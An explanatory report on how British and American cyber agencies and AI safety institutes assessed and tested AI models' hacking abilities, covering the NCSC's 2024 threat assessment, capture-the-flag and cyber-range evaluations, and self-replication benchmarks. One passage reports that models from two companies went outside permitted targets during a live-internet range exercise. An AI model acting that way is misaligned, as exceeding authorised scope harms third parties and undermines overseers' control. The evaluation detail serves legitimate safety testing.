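# How government cyber agencies have assessed AI-enabled hacking, and whether they would have tested AI models without the AI safety institutes

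## Cyber agencies, AI safety institutes and the question between them

Government cyber agencies defend a country's computer networks, gather intelligence on the people who attack them, or do both. The best known are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the United Kingdom and, in the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Since 2023 they have had to judge how artificial intelligence (AI) changes hacking, including whether it only helps criminals write better fraudulent emails or can find and exploit software flaws without an expert operating it. Over the same period, governments created AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models directly. The institutes grew out of concern about severe, even catastrophic, harm from AI, and hacking was among the abilities they set out to measure.

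The two lines of work have since converged. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump directed the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA on a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Would the agencies have begun such testing without the institutes? The answer bears on whether a government that already has a capable cyber agency also needs an institute.

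### Whom the agencies serve, and which of them hack

The British government formed the NCSC in 2016 from parts of MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The NCSC remains part of GCHQ. It says it protects businesses, public bodies and individuals. It issues guidance, helps victims recover from attacks and leads the defence against hostile states and criminal groups. It is also the national technical authority for cyber security, the body the rest of government consults for technical judgement.

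A separate British organisation, the National Cyber Force, carries out offensive hacking, the deliberate disruption of an adversary's systems. Its *About us* page describes it as a partnership, dating from 2020, between GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the Secret Intelligence Service and the defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl. Its operations include protecting military deployments overseas and disrupting terrorist groups. Its commander reports jointly to a general and to the director of GCHQ, to whom the NCSC's defenders also answer.

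CISA is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security, and it neither collects foreign intelligence nor carries out attacks. CISA (2024) describes helping the owners and operators of water plants, hospitals, schools, power plants, dams and shopping malls. It also directs the defence of the federal government's civilian networks. Few of the people who run a town's water supply hold a security clearance, so CISA's advice is of little use to them unless the agency can publish it.

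The NSA does nearly every kind of cyber work itself. Its *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency as a part of the Department of War that intercepts foreign communications, secures American ones and "enables computer network operations", an official phrase that covers hacking on the state's behalf. The agency recently revived Tailored Access Operations, an elite hacking group that dates from the 1990s, as Matishak reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026). The article also describes a reorganisation that gives AI its own "mission center", alongside one for cybersecurity. General Joshua Rudd heads both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in cyberspace, and the two share a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland.

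An agency that breaks into networks has its own reasons to find out what a new AI model can do and to keep the findings secret.

### Bletchley and the founding of the institutes

British ministers called the release of ChatGPT, in late 2022, a "Sputnik moment". In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day) with an initial £100 million. On 1 and 2 November the government hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as domains of special concern, and put safety-testing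 tools and "relevant public sector capability" on their agenda. Hacking was therefore part of the catastrophic-risk agenda from the summit onwards, before the politics changed.

At the summit the government turned the Taskforce's research team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), inside the science ministry. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first task was to set up ways of testing powerful new models before launch. Early in 2024 the institute reported that this testing had begun.

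The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas for early tests:

- abilities that would help malicious people, such as cyber-crime, chemistry, biology and disinformation
- effects on society, such as bias, psychological harm and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems
- loss of control, meaning the abilities of a model that might deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention

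Ministers gave their gravest warning about the last of these. They wrote that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Yet they gave the institute limited powers. It could not block a release, it would not certify any system as safe, and it depended on AI companies for access. Ministers argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. They expected the institute to get that knowledge from the defence and national security community. Because UK AISI was always meant to work with the cyber agencies' help, it is harder to say afterwards who contributed what.

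The United States announced its own institute during the summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body that develops measurement methods and technical standards, and gave it the job of "evaluating the most advanced AI models". The tone was milder than the British one. Officials wrote of standards, ways to authenticate AI-generated content and "emerging AI risks", but did not use the word "catastrophic", which appears in the declaration that the United States endorsed the same week.

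### From safety to security

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. It said the institute would have a new team on criminal misuse, build on the NCSC's expertise, and no longer look at bias or freedom of speech.

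Accounts differed on how much had changed. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the move as a significant change of approach, while Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change" and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The founding document only partly supports Hogarth, because it listed social effects, explicitly including bias, as one of the institute's four areas. The other areas survived, including the most speculative. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

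The American change was announced in sharper terms. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" passed off as national security, and turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute's tasks changed less than the rhetoric suggested. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and test models, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess the models of foreign adversaries. CAISI would lead the government's *unclassified* evaluations, a qualifier that is important for later events, and work with the intelligence agencies on methods.

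The American names have since changed again. The federal government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traced it to a personal campaign by the president. CAISI has become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The NSA (2026) also used the name CAISSI in a press release of 20 October, along with a new name for its own AI Security Center, announced in September 2023 and now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

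### Judging attackers and testing models

The cyber agencies have mostly produced threat assessments, which are intelligence judgements about what attackers are doing and will probably do next, while the AI safety institutes have mostly produced capability evaluations, which are hands-on tests of what a particular model can do.

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron. An analyst at a cyber agency reads police files on thirty ransomware attacks, some intercepted messages in which a criminal gang swaps tips about chatbots, and a security firm's study of recent fraudulent emails. She concludes that criminals will probably use models like Heron to write their emails within a year, but are unlikely to use them for anything harder. An evaluator at an institute tests Heron itself. He gives it fifty small programs, each containing a flaw he knows about, and it finds thirty-one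 of the flaws. Then he has it attack a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice attacks, where it takes over two of the eight machines before getting stuck. Both may be right, but they have studied different things. His tests measure some of what Heron could do for a more ambitious attacker, which her sources don't cover, but he has learned nothing about whether any criminal will bother to use it that way.

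A real assessment looks much like the first half of that story. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, combined classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It stated its conclusions in fixed terms such as "highly likely", each tied to a range of probabilities. It reported no test of any model. It used judgement to grade the "uplift" that AI would give different kinds of attacker, meaning the increase in what they can do, on a scale from minimal to significant. Evaluators want to measure uplift, for example by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not. The method is still unsettled, and a NIST draft on how to do it is open for public comment until February 2027. Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out everything it can do, as the British government acknowledged at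 the outset.

The two kinds of work also need different resources. An assessment needs secret sources and people trained to weigh them, which a cyber agency already has. An evaluation needs access to the model, preferably before release, a lot of computing power, and staff who understand machine learning. UK AISI started with a pledge of access from the leading companies and priority use of the national AI supercomputers. A cyber agency that wanted to run the same tests in 2023 would have had to obtain similar access and computing power.

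Discussions of AI and cyber security also tend to mix up three things: AI that attackers use, attacks on AI systems themselves (such as stealing a model or feeding it inputs that make it misbehave), and AI that defenders use. The NCSC analysts assessed only attackers' use. They left out threats to AI tools and noted that defenders' use would offset some of the harm, though nobody yet knew how much. Officials use the term "AI security" less consistently. In the founding document of 2023 it meant protecting AI systems from attack, whereas the "security" in the AI Security Institute's name refers to national security and crime. An agency can therefore have a long record on "AI security" without ever having examined how AI helps hackers.

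The boundaries are not perfect. A model's ability to find unknown software flaws is equally useful for exploiting them and for repairing them, so a single evaluation can inform both subjects. The NSA release of October 2026 concerned AI agents that break into systems, or move data out of them, without their users intending it, which fits none of the usual headings. Three years earlier this would have counted as loss of control, a subject for the institutes, but in 2026 the NSA, CISA and CAISSI signed joint guidance on it.

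### What would have happened without the institutes

Whether cyber agencies would have tested AI models without the institutes depends on what else is assumed to be missing. Removing UK AISI but not the Taskforce would change little, since they were the same people, so this comparison removes both. It keeps ChatGPT and the AI companies' own testing. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results. Without institutes, a cyber agency might only have read what the companies chose to show it.

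It also helps to split the question, because the parts may have different answers. The first part is whether the agencies would have studied AI-enabled hacking at all, and the best evidence on that is work that predates the institutes, together with the agencies' written mandates. Understanding the threat to British networks is part of the NCSC's job regardless of any summit, and the NSA announced its AI center some weeks before the Bletchley summit. Timing can mislead, though. The NCSC's assessment appeared less than three months after the summit and opens with a policy comment about it. The summit may have prompted the work, but it is equally possible that officials added a topical preface to work already under way.

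It is much less clear whether the agencies would have tested models hands-on before release. Their mandates are limited evidence, because many agencies don't do everything they are allowed to do. Better evidence is who built the tests an agency now relies on. Writing about the 2026 executive order, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the government's classified assessments may build on evaluations CAISI already performs. The NSA's testing is good evidence of what it would have done alone if it wrote its own methods, but weak evidence if it took over an institute's. Countries that had a cyber agency but no institute are the closest thing to a control group, though an imperfect one, because their officials could read what the British and Americans published and had less reason to repeat it.

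Another question is whether the cyber agencies would have tested AI models as early and as openly as the institutes did. The dates of the first tests and the rules on secrecy are both relevant. UK AISI promised at its founding to make its work available to the world, and CAISI's mandate requires its evaluations to be unclassified, but the threshold in the executive order is classified.

The political changes of 2025 removed some of the institutes' original rationale but left the institutes in place. New governments in both countries dropped the word "safety" but kept the cyber testing. This is fair evidence that politicians who care little for talk of catastrophe support such testing, but weaker evidence that they would have started it. Keeping a working team is easier than founding one, and the institutes may have helped create the demand for testing. Kyle justified the new focus by citing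 a clear rise, over the previous eighteen months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and the Taskforce and its successor had been testing models for almost exactly that period.

Secrecy limits all these comparisons, because outsiders can establish what the agencies published much more reliably than what they knew. The NSA or GCHQ may have been testing models privately in 2023. They rarely discuss their operations, so their silence is poor evidence that they were not.

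## What the AI safety institutes tested

A cyber agency could fairly be said to have matched the institutes' work if it had produced the same information, even with different tests, since two competent teams would never write identical ones. It would have had to learn how far each leading model could get with a hacking job without help, and how that compared with earlier models and skilled people. It would have needed the answer before the model's release or within days of it, without taking the company's word. It would also have had to publish enough for others to act on, because otherwise everyone outside government would have had only the companies' own figures. An analyst who tried out a chatbot for an afternoon and filed a classified note would not have met this standard.

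### How a test runs

Under their voluntary agreements with developers, the institutes get access to a model only shortly before its release. Mahmoud Ghanem, a cyber researcher at UK AISI, explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute chose early on to focus on tests a computer can mark, partly because it often has only a brief window with a new model. The window was still brief in late 2026. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

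By 2026 the institutes were testing American models with their cyber safeguards switched off, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking. The scores therefore measure what the models can do without these safeguards, which the public versions have.

To let a chatbot attack a computer, evaluators connect it to a simple program called an agent. The program sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, which include a command line and standard security software. The model writes its reasoning and proposes a command. The program runs the command on an isolated machine, adds the output to the record and prompts the model for the next step. This continues until the model succeeds or uses up its budget, which evaluators count in messages or in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A larger budget usually produces a better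 score, so a score means little unless the budget is reported with it.

### Puzzles graded by skill

The oldest tests come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable machine to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can mark the answer instantly, and evaluators can also learn how hard a public challenge is for humans, because hundreds of people may have attempted it. But players post their solutions online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data. UK AISI therefore also commissioned private tasks, and did so before adapting any public ones.

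The institute rates each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. The lowest level is technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with no security background. The next levels are apprentice (one to three years in the security profession), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert. The top two levels are for nation-state hackers.

UK AISI and US AISI, as CAISI was then called, used this approach in their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the autumn of 2024. They published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report. According to the report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the British set had 47 tasks, 32 of them private. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 90% of the non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice ones, up from 82% and 29%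 for the previous version. There were only 14 apprentice tasks, so the upgraded model solved five of them and the previous version four. US AISI used 40 public challenges and found no difference larger than measurement error.

British testers also worked with the model and gave it hints, to find out how much human help it needed to get past a failure. On one apprentice-level network task, it produced a correct plan but could not carry it out, even with help.

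These results gave little cause for alarm, but the institutes warned against treating them as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. The test set contained no tasks at the two nation-state levels. It also left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and writing malicious code, both of which are on UK AISI's list of relevant skills. The exercise mattered more as a precedent, because two governments had tested a commercial model before its release, told the company what they found and published the method in enough detail for others to criticise it. US AISI and UK AISI soon repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before launch.

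The skill scale also made later results easy to understand. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### How long a human would take

UK AISI also measures task difficulty in hours of expert work. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. Researchers timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in UK AISI's CTF-style suite and used expert estimates for the rest. They then used each model's successes and failures to calculate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

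In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two new models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

The exact numbers are uncertain because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, few experts have been timed on those six, and each trend line is based on a small number of models. The suite had also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which the institute chose to keep old and new results comparable. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

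### From puzzles to networks

UK AISI had started to move beyond CTF puzzles well before then. Ghanem listed ways these tasks differ from real intrusions. They mostly run on one operating system, and every machine can usually reach every other. They contain few false leads and little of the tedious exploration that takes up a real intruder's time. Hardly any check whether a defender would have noticed the attack. The institute found no suitable cyber range, because the existing ones were meant for training people or testing the much weaker AI of the early 2020s. Ghanem suspected that the people able to build realistic ranges were busy defending real networks.

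UK AISI built its own cyber ranges with help from SpecterOps, a commercial security firm whose sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, includes the institute's thanks. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), evaluators group the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress, and they give each run up to 100 million tokens.

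Mythos Preview, which soon figured in Washington's debate about government testing, was the first model to complete the whole attack. In UK AISI's April evaluation, it did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which was built around industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it was given access.

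Within weeks, Anthropic supplied a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. A single test before release would have missed this, because the newer version had the same name.

### Chinese models

CAISI has devoted more of its published work to comparing American and Chinese models, as President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to. Its first such study, in September 2025, found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" when it announced the results.

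In its next large study, in April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It needed no agreement with the developer because the model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download and run it. The previous result suited the minister so well that it invited suspicion, but in this study CAISI took sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that favoured American companies, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. The cyber test used 285 difficult CTF challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University. CAISI ran only a sample of them on DeepSeek V4 and inferred the rest, estimating that the model would solve 32%. That was level with the small GPT-5.4 mini and well behind Opus 4.6 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (71%).

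To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then converts θ into a score on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the American model's odds of success on any given task were about fourteen times as high. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at eight months, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. But CAISI's estimate covers mathematics, science and abstract reasoning as well as hacking, so it does not measure cyber capability alone.

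The two institutes worked together on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and moved much faster. Moonshot released the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody would be able to recall it. The institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The assessment included developing exploits, which are working code that turns a known flaw into some degree of control over a system. Writing an exploit is usually much harder than identifying the flaw. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code of its choice on the target.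 Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the frontier. The practical gap is probably smaller than the gap in scores, because the American models were tested without their safeguards, which ordinary users cannot turn off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal who downloads it gets roughly the capability the institutes measured.

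Open models' lower cost further narrows their gap with closed models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, in UK AISI's own comparison, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4.

### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones had put a route through it for the model to find, which was a weakness in all of these network results. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range without such a route. It imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it follows many standard defensive practices. Constantin reported that SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The institute expected it to remain difficult for some time.

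Models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, 11 by GPT-6 Astra and 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra. A typical run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The five months spent building the test don't indicate how long it takes to solve, though some news coverage compared them with those five hours.

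The institute's staff were most struck by how the models worked. The models treated the network as an open problem, formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The results also gave outside support to OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. Britain's NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

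Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explained that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended, although it gave them no passwords. The runs therefore cannot show that a model would have broken in from outside. They can still be compared with The Last Ones, where models also start inside. The extra access cannot fully explain the results, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, even though it had nearly finished The Last Ones in UK AISI's summer comparison. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

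### The distance from a real attack

None of these networks had human defenders. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders, and The Last Ones did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Ghanem said in early 2025 that a model's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. In April 2026 UK AISI promised ranges with active monitoring and live response to incidents. The hardest range it had reported on by December still had no people monitoring it or responding to incidents, so no published test has shown whether a leading model could stay hidden from a competent security team.

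The networks are also small and tidy. Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search through. In the summer of 2026 David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that evaluators were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater sells a rival form of testing and his comment predates Zero Energy, but the institutes' own caveats are nearly as strong. UK AISI has tried to get round the problem by running models against a staging copy of its own research platform for two weeks, which helped its staff find and fix several real misconfigurations. The target was realistic, but the exercise concerned defence.

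More realistic tests also carry risks. OpenAI later disclosed that models from two companies went outside the permitted targets in some runs of a UK AISI range exercise, which began on 25 July 2026 and had live internet access.

The institutes argue that their tests mostly err by understating a model's skill. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and attackers may use more tokens than that. UK AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the tests exaggerate a model's skill, but it does not address the lack of defenders in the tests, since extra tokens are little use to an intruder whom defenders have already shut out.

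Better ranges will not show what criminals and foreign states do. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Yet Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the large number of newly found flaws. By then models had been finishing The Last Ones for seven months. UK AISI leaves this part of the problem to others. It says it tracks the rate of progress to help government prepare, and that bodies such as the NCSC turn the findings into advice for businesses.

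### Whose ideas were these?

Much of this work has origins unrelated to fears of catastrophe. Hackers invented capture-the-flag, companies had long trained their staff on cyber ranges, and two universities supplied the challenges and the exploit benchmark that CAISI used. Private firms have arrived at similar designs. Axios listed offensive benchmarks from Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI, and the training company Hack The Box launched a range for AI agents and humans in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). A cyber agency that set out to test AI models would very likely have used the same kinds of task.

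It might have reached that point later. UK AISI seems to have helped create the market for ranges. Ghanem had found nothing suitable on the market ten months before Hack The Box's launch, and SpecterOps now cites its work for the institute when advertising ranges to other customers.

It is harder to tell whether access before release depended on concern about catastrophic risk. Any security tester would rather examine a product before its launch than after. But companies do not normally give governments unreleased products to test, and AI companies promised to do so in 2023 amid talk of catastrophic risk. An agency that asked on ordinary security grounds might also have been given early access, or it might have had to wait for the public version.

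UK AISI's interest in autonomy fits its founding mandate more closely. The institute wants to know what a model does without human help, and how fast that is changing. Most hackers have no reason to leave a model to work alone, so a tester concerned only with present-day crime would have spent more time on people and models working together. The clearest example is RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025 to measure whether a model can copy itself to new machines, one of the dangers that ministers had listed under loss of control. Even this has a precedent in ordinary security work, which has dealt with self-copying programs since the computer worms of the 1980s.

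The mandate's influence may be clearest in the work UK AISI cut back. By early 2025, its cyber team was running fewer controlled experiments on whether AI helps people commit fraud or write targeted phishing emails. Ghanem said the team still considered the risk serious, but thought the evidence for it was already good enough and that its own skills were better used elsewhere. An agency that helps phishing victims every day might well have kept those experiments and put off testing models on the 32-step network attack.

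## The NCSC's assessment of January 2024

On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how AI would change hacking over the next two years. It expected AI to make familiar attacks more common and more effective, and thought new kinds of attack were unlikely before 2025. Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the NCSC's press release.

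NCSC Assessment, the agency's team of intelligence analysts, made the forecast. Its job is to give policymakers independent judgements, and it belongs to a profession that spans the British government and has common standards of method.

The published text names no attacker, incident or AI model. It states that every type of attacker was already using AI to some degree, but gives no examples. An outsider therefore cannot tell which judgements come from classified intelligence and which from industry, academic or public sources. The grades for how much AI would help attackers are expert opinion and are not based on model tests.

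### Putting numbers on the words

Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation, traced British analysts' fixed terms for likelihood to its own work in the early 2000s. Each term in this "probability yardstick" stands for a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
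| Likely, or probable | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

The gaps are deliberate, because a continuous scale would make the judgements look more accurate than they are. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a similar reason for expressing probability in words: most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

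The NCSC analysts wrote that AI would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95%) increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. They were less sure about ransomware, the malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. They expected AI to help novices break into networks, and thought this would "likely" (55–75%) add to the ransomware threat, which left at least a one-in-four chance that it would not. The NCSC nevertheless put ransomware in the headline of its press release, and at one point in the release it left out the word "likely".

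The near-certain forecast is hard to check because the analysts gave no baseline for the volume of attacks and no way to separate the effect of AI from other causes. They wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI effectively, but such increases are a poor indicator because they can have many causes. Two months earlier, in its *Annual Review 2023*, the NCSC had recorded a 64% rise in reports of cyber attacks, which it attributed to a change in how it collected the data.

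In addition to the probability scale, the 2025 guidance describes a scale of high, moderate or low confidence for the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. The January 2024 assessment has no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell a forecast based on strong intelligence from an educated guess.

### Which attackers gain, and at what stage

The analysts relied mainly on a table of "uplift" for three classes of attacker and five stages or elements of an attack. The five are reconnaissance (research on the target); social engineering, grouped with phishing and password theft; tools (malicious programs and exploits); lateral movement (spreading from the first machine to others on the same network); and exfiltration (the theft of data).

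| | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools | Realistic possibility, size not given | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
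| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The grades run from minimal through moderate to plain "uplift" and then significant, so "uplift" without an adjective is the second-highest grade.

AI helps novices most with social engineering because many of them lack the skill to write fluent messages. A language model avoids the spelling and translation mistakes that often give away a fraudulent email. But the table rates how much AI improves each group's abilities, not how dangerous the group is. A hacktivist who improves greatly from a low base may still be mediocre, and is a less serious opponent than a foreign intelligence service that gains almost nothing.

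In the NCSC's assessment, AI helps all three classes of attacker equally with exfiltration. A gang that has copied a company's files has to find the documents the company would pay to keep private, and AI can speed up the search by summarising the files. The analysts thought this would make attacks more damaging even if the break-in did not change.

The NCSC expected AI to help least with lateral movement. It judged that AI would probably make existing techniques more efficient, but that the work would still depend on human expertise, so people without it would gain nothing. UK AISI later built The Last Ones largely around this stage of an attack.

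The row for tools is the least clear. For the most capable states, the analysts gave the likelihood of a gain but not its size. They predicted a moderate gain for novices, yet wrote elsewhere that any uplift in developing malware and exploits was "highly likely" to be confined to already capable attackers. Both statements could be true if novices bought their tools, since the analysts expected skilled groups to pass AI-enabled tools on to them. The analysts did not explain in the published text whether they meant this.

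### Why advanced uses would have to wait

The analysts thought it "unlikely" (a probability of 25–35%) that attackers would achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025. Read strictly, that forecast covered only the eleven months after publication, although the assessment as a whole looked two years ahead. They did not define advanced uses, but their main example was AI-written malware that current security filters fail to catch.

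The NCSC reasoned that a model could write such malware only if it had learned from a large collection of good exploits, which few attackers have. It saw only a realistic possibility that even highly capable states held enough malware to train one. An attacker would also need equipment, time, money and people skilled in both hacking and AI. The NCSC therefore considered it highly likely (80–90%) that the more sophisticated uses would remain restricted to attackers with those resources. It thought established criminal groups would probably have enough data and money to make some gains.

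The analysts expected these barriers to weaken. Each successful theft would give attackers more data to train their systems on. Capable groups would almost certainly sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay, much as ransomware gangs already rented out their software. The National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, said in the press release that criminals had already begun offering generative AI as a service.

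Much of this reasoning assumes that attackers have to train their own models. If an AI company sells access to a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws, an attacker needs neither the collection of malware nor the AI specialists. The analysts noted that public models had already largely removed the need for attackers to build their own for simple jobs such as targeted phishing. They also saw a realistic possibility that expertise and data would become less important as better models spread, but they didn't say when. Tests of the leading commercial models would have been most useful to them on this question, because such tests show how much hacking a model can do without special training by the attacker.

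### The assumption of no breakthrough

All the probabilities in the assessment are conditional on there being "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as a hypothetical one that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The analysts wrote that the assumption should be kept under review, since a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet.

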